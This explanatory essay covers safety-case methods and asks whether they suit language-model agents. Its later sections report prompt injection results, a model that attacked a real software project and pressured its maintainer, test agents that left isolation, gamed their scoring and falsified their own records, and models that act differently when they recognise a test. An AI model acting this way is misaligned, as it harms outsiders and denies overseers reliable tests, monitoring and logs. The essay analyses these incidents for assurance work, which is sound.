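A reviewer who is 95 percent sure of each claim in a safety case may still have good reason to doubt its conclusion. If the conclusion depends on ten independent claims all being true, the chance that they are is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

Claims in a real safety case are rarely independent. If a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of ten claims, the chance that all ten are true could be as high as 95 percent when a single mistake would make them all false together, but is only 50 percent when the doubts never overlap. The lowest figure is the safest to use because it assumes nothing about independence. Reviewers calculate it by adding up the doubts (ten times 5 percent) and subtracting the total from 100 percent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes this "sum of doubts" calculation. To be 95 percent sure of the conclusion this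 way, a reviewer has to be 99.5 percent sure of each claim.

Several pieces of evidence for the same claim increase confidence in it, as long as they cannot all be wrong for the same reason. A camera and a laser scanner back each other up well on a clear day, but less well in heavy rain, which can impair both. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore calculate confidence differently depending on how independent and diverse the supporting claims are (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025).

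The harder problem is that the 95 percent is usually somebody's opinion. Researchers have proposed elaborate methods for combining such opinions. One requires a degree of belief for every piece of evidence and more numbers for the links in the argument. But when Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published examples of several methods, they had little success or found the results implausible. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) recounts this and reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real cases. Most relied on review by colleagues, checklists, or a search for reasons why a claim might be false. They were wary of numerical methods.

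### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Engineers call such a reason a defeater. For the delivery robot, one defeater is that the trials took place near the maker's office, where pedestrians had learned to keep out of the robot's way. The designers could answer it by repeating the trials in another district.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters a central part of their method. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), restricts arguments to five types of building block, which makes gaps easier to see, and favours steps whose conclusions follow strictly from their premises. Engineers also look for counterclaims, and can write a whole countercase against the system. They have to record any defeater they cannot resolve as a remaining doubt, which somebody must accept. The aim is to counter confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only evidence for what one already believes.

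Some researchers would measure confidence by the share of defeaters resolved, so that a case with eight of its ten defeaters resolved scores eight out of ten. This rewards a team for finding defeaters that are easy to resolve, and it gives a doubt about the paintwork the same weight as a doubt about the brakes. Researchers also disagree about whether resolving a defeater should leave people more confident than they were before anyone raised it. It reasonably can if the search for defeaters was serious, because the claim has then survived a determined attempt to refute it.

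Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) allows the claims themselves to contain probabilities. Testers can check the claim that "the network detects at most one person in 1,000 too late", but "we are 95 percent confident in this safety case" is much harder to test. The method has few users so far, and no more than two of the 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed named it as a way of gaining confidence.

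### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case finished the year before had declared the aircraft safe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, is still one of the strongest criticisms of safety cases.

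The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the main findings on an aircraft's safety case, which took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and was "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. Those involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained how this happened. The defence ministry left the whole safety case to the manufacturer. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base took part, and few there knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. A proper review would have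 shown that the work was unfinished.

The 30-year record was misleading because the aircraft were older and the air force had been flying them much more heavily since the late 1990s. A driverless car's past mileage can be misleading in the same way after a software update or a move to a new city.

Haddon-Cave listed twelve common faults of military safety cases. Many were too long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Some authors had never seen the equipment, and auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure instead of whether the argument was good. The inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard several of the same complaints. The delivery robot's case, like others in Goal Structuring Notation, begins with the conclusion that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave warned that the notation can make matters worse, because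 the authors then look for support for that conclusion.

### What the reforms changed

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable and wanted to keep them. He recommended shorter documents in plain language that focused on the worst risks, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment in writing and updating them. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would stop assuming the system was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority, which it created after the inquiry (UK MAA, 2014).

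Haddon-Cave wanted the armed services to write these cases themselves, while Consumer Reports wants independent experts to check carmakers' cases. Both demands can be met if people who know the system write the case and outsiders look for flaws in it, as ARIA's red teams do with software.

There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and much of the research records what practitioners think. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the usual criticisms, which include poor guidance, confirmation bias and dependence on a good regulatory culture. A direct test is difficult because serious accidents are rare, and industries that use safety cases differ from others in many ways. The Nimrod disaster doesn't settle the question, because the aircraft might have been lost without a safety case too. Planting errors in a safety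 case would show how many of them reviewers find, and the same technique could test other assurance methods.

### What trust questionnaires measure

A sound safety case doesn't show the council whether pedestrians trust the robot. Psychologists usually measure trust by asking people about it. In a widely used questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate twelve statements, such as "The system is dependable" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7. On Schaefer's scale for robots, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will show qualities such as reliability.

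Experiments have found both too much trust in automated systems and too little. In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people through a building and then simulated a fire with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it navigate badly. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it do better than a human.

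A friendly voice might raise the delivery robot's trust score without improving its network's ability to detect people, so such scores are not evidence of trustworthiness. Testers learn more by counting how often people rely on the system when it is wrong and how often they overrule it when it is right.

Trust belongs in the safety case as evidence about how people will behave. Pedestrians who have seen the robot stop hundreds of times may start stepping out less than 1.55 metres in front of it, too close for it to stop in time. The robot's good record could therefore undermine an assumption behind the stopping proof. The designers should measure how close people step, before and after launch.

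### Stars for trustworthiness

Chance and colleagues propose a way to turn the evidence into a score. Users, regulators, developers and others with an interest in the system first choose the qualities that matter for its use and rate the risk attached to each. Assessors then check each quality against a standard, using more methods where the risk is higher, and plot the results beside the minimum levels. In the example, an invented swarm of robots meets most of its minimums but spends too much time idle, so the remedy is to use fewer robots. Chance and colleagues suggest a simpler three-grade rating for the general public.

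| Grade | Evidence | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | One method of assessment and minimum compliance with standards | Low risk |
| Middle | One or two methods, the recommended level of compliance and an attempt to calibrate users' trust | Low to moderate risk |
| Highest | At least two different methods, full compliance and extensive calibration of users' trust | Any risk |

The scheme sets a separate minimum for each quality, so excellent privacy cannot make up for bad brakes. Makers get credit for matching users' trust to what the system can do, but not for merely increasing that trust.

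However, the grades reflect the amount and variety of evidence more than the remaining risk. A proof and a simulation are different methods, and their results for the delivery robot's braking could agree perfectly even though neither tests its network in fog. "Full compliance" also means little where the manufacturer can choose the threshold, as the draft European standard on risk management allows. Chance and colleagues call the scheme a vision and have illustrated it only with the invented swarm.

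They compare the rating to the padlock shown beside web addresses in browsers. The padlock is a discouraging precedent because it meant only that the connection was encrypted, and fraudulent websites could have one too. Google found that only 11 percent of people in a study understood it correctly, and replaced it in Chrome in 2023. Similarly, a council that saw only the delivery robot's star rating would have no reason to ask about fog.

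## Do these requirements carry over to software agents built on language models?

The delivery robot does one job, on pavements that its makers can describe. The company that runs it might also use a software agent to answer customers' emails, rebook deliveries and pay refunds. Most such agents combine a language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, with ordinary software that carries out the commands the model writes. To deal with a complaint, the model might write a command to look up the parcel, read the result, then write a reply to the customer and a command to refund £4.

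People give the agent its task in ordinary language, and an instruction like "Sort out Mrs Patel's complaint" doesn't specify what a good outcome is or what the agent must not do along the way. The range of possible actions is also hardly bounded. A car can only steer, accelerate and brake, but an agent with a web browser can do most of what a person can do with one. In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a false tip, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police, but probably nobody writing requirements for a browsing agent would have thought to forbid submitting one.

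The maker of a robot taxi can name the city it will drive in, its top speed and the weather it can handle. A developer of language models cannot describe operating conditions in the same way, because its customers use the same model to write code, draft contracts or test computer security. Evidence from one of these uses may be of little help in judging another.

### A specification in ordinary language

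The nearest thing to a specification for such a model is a behaviour document, in which the developer describes how it wants the model to act. OpenAI's behaviour document is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "our formal framework for model behavior", where "formal" means official, not mathematical.

OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that faithfulness is the foundation and requires the model to understand what people intend and value instead of following their words literally. In an example from the document, cited in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model that helps somebody compare job offers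 may use a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

That guidance is sensible, but it is not a rule that a computer can check. The table shows how the email agent's requirements become harder to check as they get closer to what people want.

| Requirement for the email agent | How somebody could check it |
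|---|---|
| No refund exceeds the price of the delivery | A short program compares two numbers before each payment |
| No reply reveals another customer's address | A program searches for addresses, but may miss some that customers wrote in unusual ways |
| Each reply answers the customer's question | People, or another language model, read a sample and mark it |
| The agent is faithful to the customer's intent | Somebody finds out what the customer intended, which the customer may not have decided |

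Engineers could prove that the company's software enforces the refund rule. For the last two requirements, they can only estimate how often the agent complies, and the estimate depends on who grades the responses. OpenAI measures compliance this way, and in 2025 it was testing its models on prompts that AI had generated and experts had reviewed, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. Such tests are most useful if they include hard cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts and complains that several principles already settle many of the new examples, so those examples don't show what to do when the values conflict.

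The vagueness is partly deliberate, because a precise rule can still be the wrong one, like the instruction to the robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. OpenAI instead asks for faithfulness to intent, which describes what people need better but is harder to verify against. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document. Users can explicitly override parts of it, including the control of side effects, which the revision made a user-level principle.

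### Proving the output correct

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by checking what the agent produces instead of the agent. Suppose the company asks an agent to plan tomorrow's deliveries. A valid plan gives every parcel to exactly one robot, loads no robot beyond 20 kilograms and sends none further than its battery allows. A few dozen lines of ordinary code can check all this in moments. Engineers can prove that code correct, so they can verify a plan without understanding the network that found it. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme applies the same idea to security software.

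Running an agent's output through a checker works well for plans, calculations and code, because people can write down what makes them correct. It doesn't work for a letter to an upset customer. It also covers only the result, so the checker would accept a correct delivery plan even if the agent had broken into a competitor's computer to copy its routes.

The company therefore also needs to control the steps the agent takes to reach its result. It can adapt run-time assurance for this by using a simple program that refuses any command that breaks a rule, as long as every command has to pass through the program.

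### Hostile text

Testers of an image network can limit an attacker to tiny changes in each pixel, but text has no agreed equivalent. The number of altered words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while adding a paragraph of pleasantries may not affect it.

The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A customer's email might contain a line telling the agent to refund every order that month. Ordinary programs keep their instructions apart from their data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and can mistake one for the other.

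AgentDojo, a 2024 test by Debenedetti and colleagues, gave agents tasks such as managing email and banking while attackers planted instructions in the data. The attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25 percent of cases, and adding a separate program to detect attacks cut this to 8 percent. Results against fixed attacks can be too optimistic, as they were for image networks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks for twelve published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

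Developers have made progress since 2024. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an adaptive automated attacker succeeded about 1 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser. Whether that is good enough depends on how many attacks the agent faces. If the email agent received 100 hostile messages a day and 1 percent of them worked, it would obey an attacker about once a day.

### The same task twice

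A conventional program gives the same answer to the same input, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. An average score doesn't show how consistent an agent is. One agent that scores 90 percent might always succeed at nine tasks in ten and always fail at the tenth. Another might have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at every task, and would then have only a 43 percent chance of completing the same task eight times in a row. An operator could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but couldn't predict which attempts the second would fail.

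In 2024, Yao and colleagues used τ-bench to measure how consistently agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The leading model they tested completed fewer than half the tasks on average, and in the shop its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was below 25 percent. Newer models do much better, but few benchmarks report how often agents succeed repeatedly at the same task.

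UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in April 2026 that users' phrasing also affects how much a model flatters or agrees with them. The institute has since found a more serious kind of inconsistency, after an incident in one of its own tests. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a computer security exercise with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. The model tried to slip malicious code into a real, unrelated software project, and it created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted.

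Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it was left to carry on with its task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs with the full set. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Instructions normally come from the user or developer, not from a summary, so this doesn't show how often the model would ignore a direct order.

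Five of the other six models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm somebody. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in only three of the seven models. An assessor who interviews an agent about its rules therefore learns little about what it will do several hours into a difficult task, and may get a different impression by asking a different question.

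The result also varied between replays, so a single replay could have made Mythos 5 look safe. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's separate analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from one point in the original transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

### Agents that left their test environment

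In another incident that month, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

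Mistakes in the test left many of the agents with impossible tasks. These agents looked for other ways to get a passing score, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. This is a robustness failure, since the designers had not planned for impossible tasks. It is also a specification failure, because the agents pursued the score instead of the skill that OpenAI wanted it to measure.

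The incident is a bigger problem for assurance than an ordinary malfunction because the agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agents had succeeded in some places, always on a small scale. Safety cases rely on records that the system cannot alter, so a developer would have to show that the agent cannot change its own records.

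The transcripts were too long and numerous for people to read in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Wijk said that the AI analysis was often swayed by the agents' reasoning and was "very credulous" (quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation and the time investigators spent on its premises.

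### Models that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the attack by Mythos 5 was a one-off. They ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, two to five times each, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempt | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | It rarely wrote that the exercise might be a test of its conduct (2% of runs) |
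| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | In 89% of runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | It ran out of space in 153 runs, so the true rate could be higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | In 24% of runs it wrote that its results were fabricated |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | It suspected a test of its conduct much more often than Mythos 5 did |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | The same |
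| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | The same |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models behaved far better than Mythos 5, but they also wrote far more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from recognising the test.

Test results are weaker evidence if models can recognise the tests. By the rule of three, no attempts in 300 independent runs would give 95 percent confidence that Opus 5.5 attempts such an attack in at most 1 percent of similar situations. But if a model recognised 95 percent of the runs as tests and always behaved well in those, only 15 runs would provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, and seeing no attempts in 15 runs is compatible with a rate of almost 20 percent. Running more tests of the same kind would help much less than making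 them harder to recognise.

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Because programmers had written that software, investigators could find it and prosecutors could ask who had ordered it. A language model may similarly learn to tell tests from real use, but without anybody intending it and without a line of code that investigators could find.

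Mistaking reality for a test causes the opposite error. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by writing that the maintainer was part of the simulation, but its reasons were poor. For example, it often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that no human was in charge of the project, though many human programmers use such assistants. OpenAI found that in 0.76 percent of its internal use, where the work was real, its models wrote that they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real. Anthropic is more cautious about its simulated replay of a similar incident, in which Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after writing that the setting was simulated.

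Monitoring agents in real use would avoid the artificial setting of tests, but an agent's poor reasoning can still mislead the monitor. Many monitors are language models that read this reasoning. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged one of the company's own incidents because the agent's reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

### What regulators and standards bodies are doing

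Standards for agents are at a much earlier stage than those for aircraft or even robot taxis. In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 so that people could adopt agents with confidence (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). The initiative covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). NIST began by asking for comments on agent security by 9 March and on identity by 2 April, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Identity matters for accountability because an investigator has to be able to establish which agent acted and on whose authority.

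American developers still decide for themselves whether to report incidents and whether to release a model. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress, wants to make incident reporting compulsory. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers had safety concerns, though no regulator required the delay.

Whether the EU's AI Act applies to a test can depend on when and where the test takes place. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A company whose agent escaped from a laboratory test could argue that the exemption holds because it never planned a real-world trial. A regulator could answer that a test with a route to outside computers was not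 properly simulated. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model already on sale, and the attack on Hugging Face involved both a named OpenAI model and an internal one.

### Can engineers adapt the existing methods?

Those who think the requirements carry over can point to the email agent. The company could give it only four commands: look up the parcels of the customer who wrote, rebook one of them, refund up to the price paid, and reply to that customer. A hostile email could then cause at most a wrong refund, a wrong booking or a bad reply. The company can estimate the cost of these errors, limit the number per day, and write a safety case that doesn't assume the model behaves well. Engineers have long handled untrusted components this way.

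Agents are also easier to experiment on than cars. Järviniemi and colleagues ran each model 225 times from the same point in one incident and varied what it knew, which crash investigators cannot do with a driver.

The opposing argument is that existing methods assume a system that doesn't work against its own safeguards. Unlike fog or worn brakes, an agent pursuing a goal may find gaps in its monitor. A camera and a laser scanner make fairly independent mistakes, whereas the same bad argument may mislead both an agent and a monitor that is itself a language model. Some safety arguments also stop holding as models improve. In 2024 the British institute published a template for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do harm, and that argument fails for a successor that has the skill.

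The methods carry over when a separate program can enforce narrow permissions, because the evidence then concerns that program. They carry over badly when safety depends on what the model chooses to do with wide access, because the evidence then comes from tests of its choices, which are less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) similarly argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A laboratory can do that by disconnecting the test environment from the internet, but a company that sells an agent to book travel, buy supplies and repair software across the web cannot disconnect it, because the agent needs the internet for those tasks.
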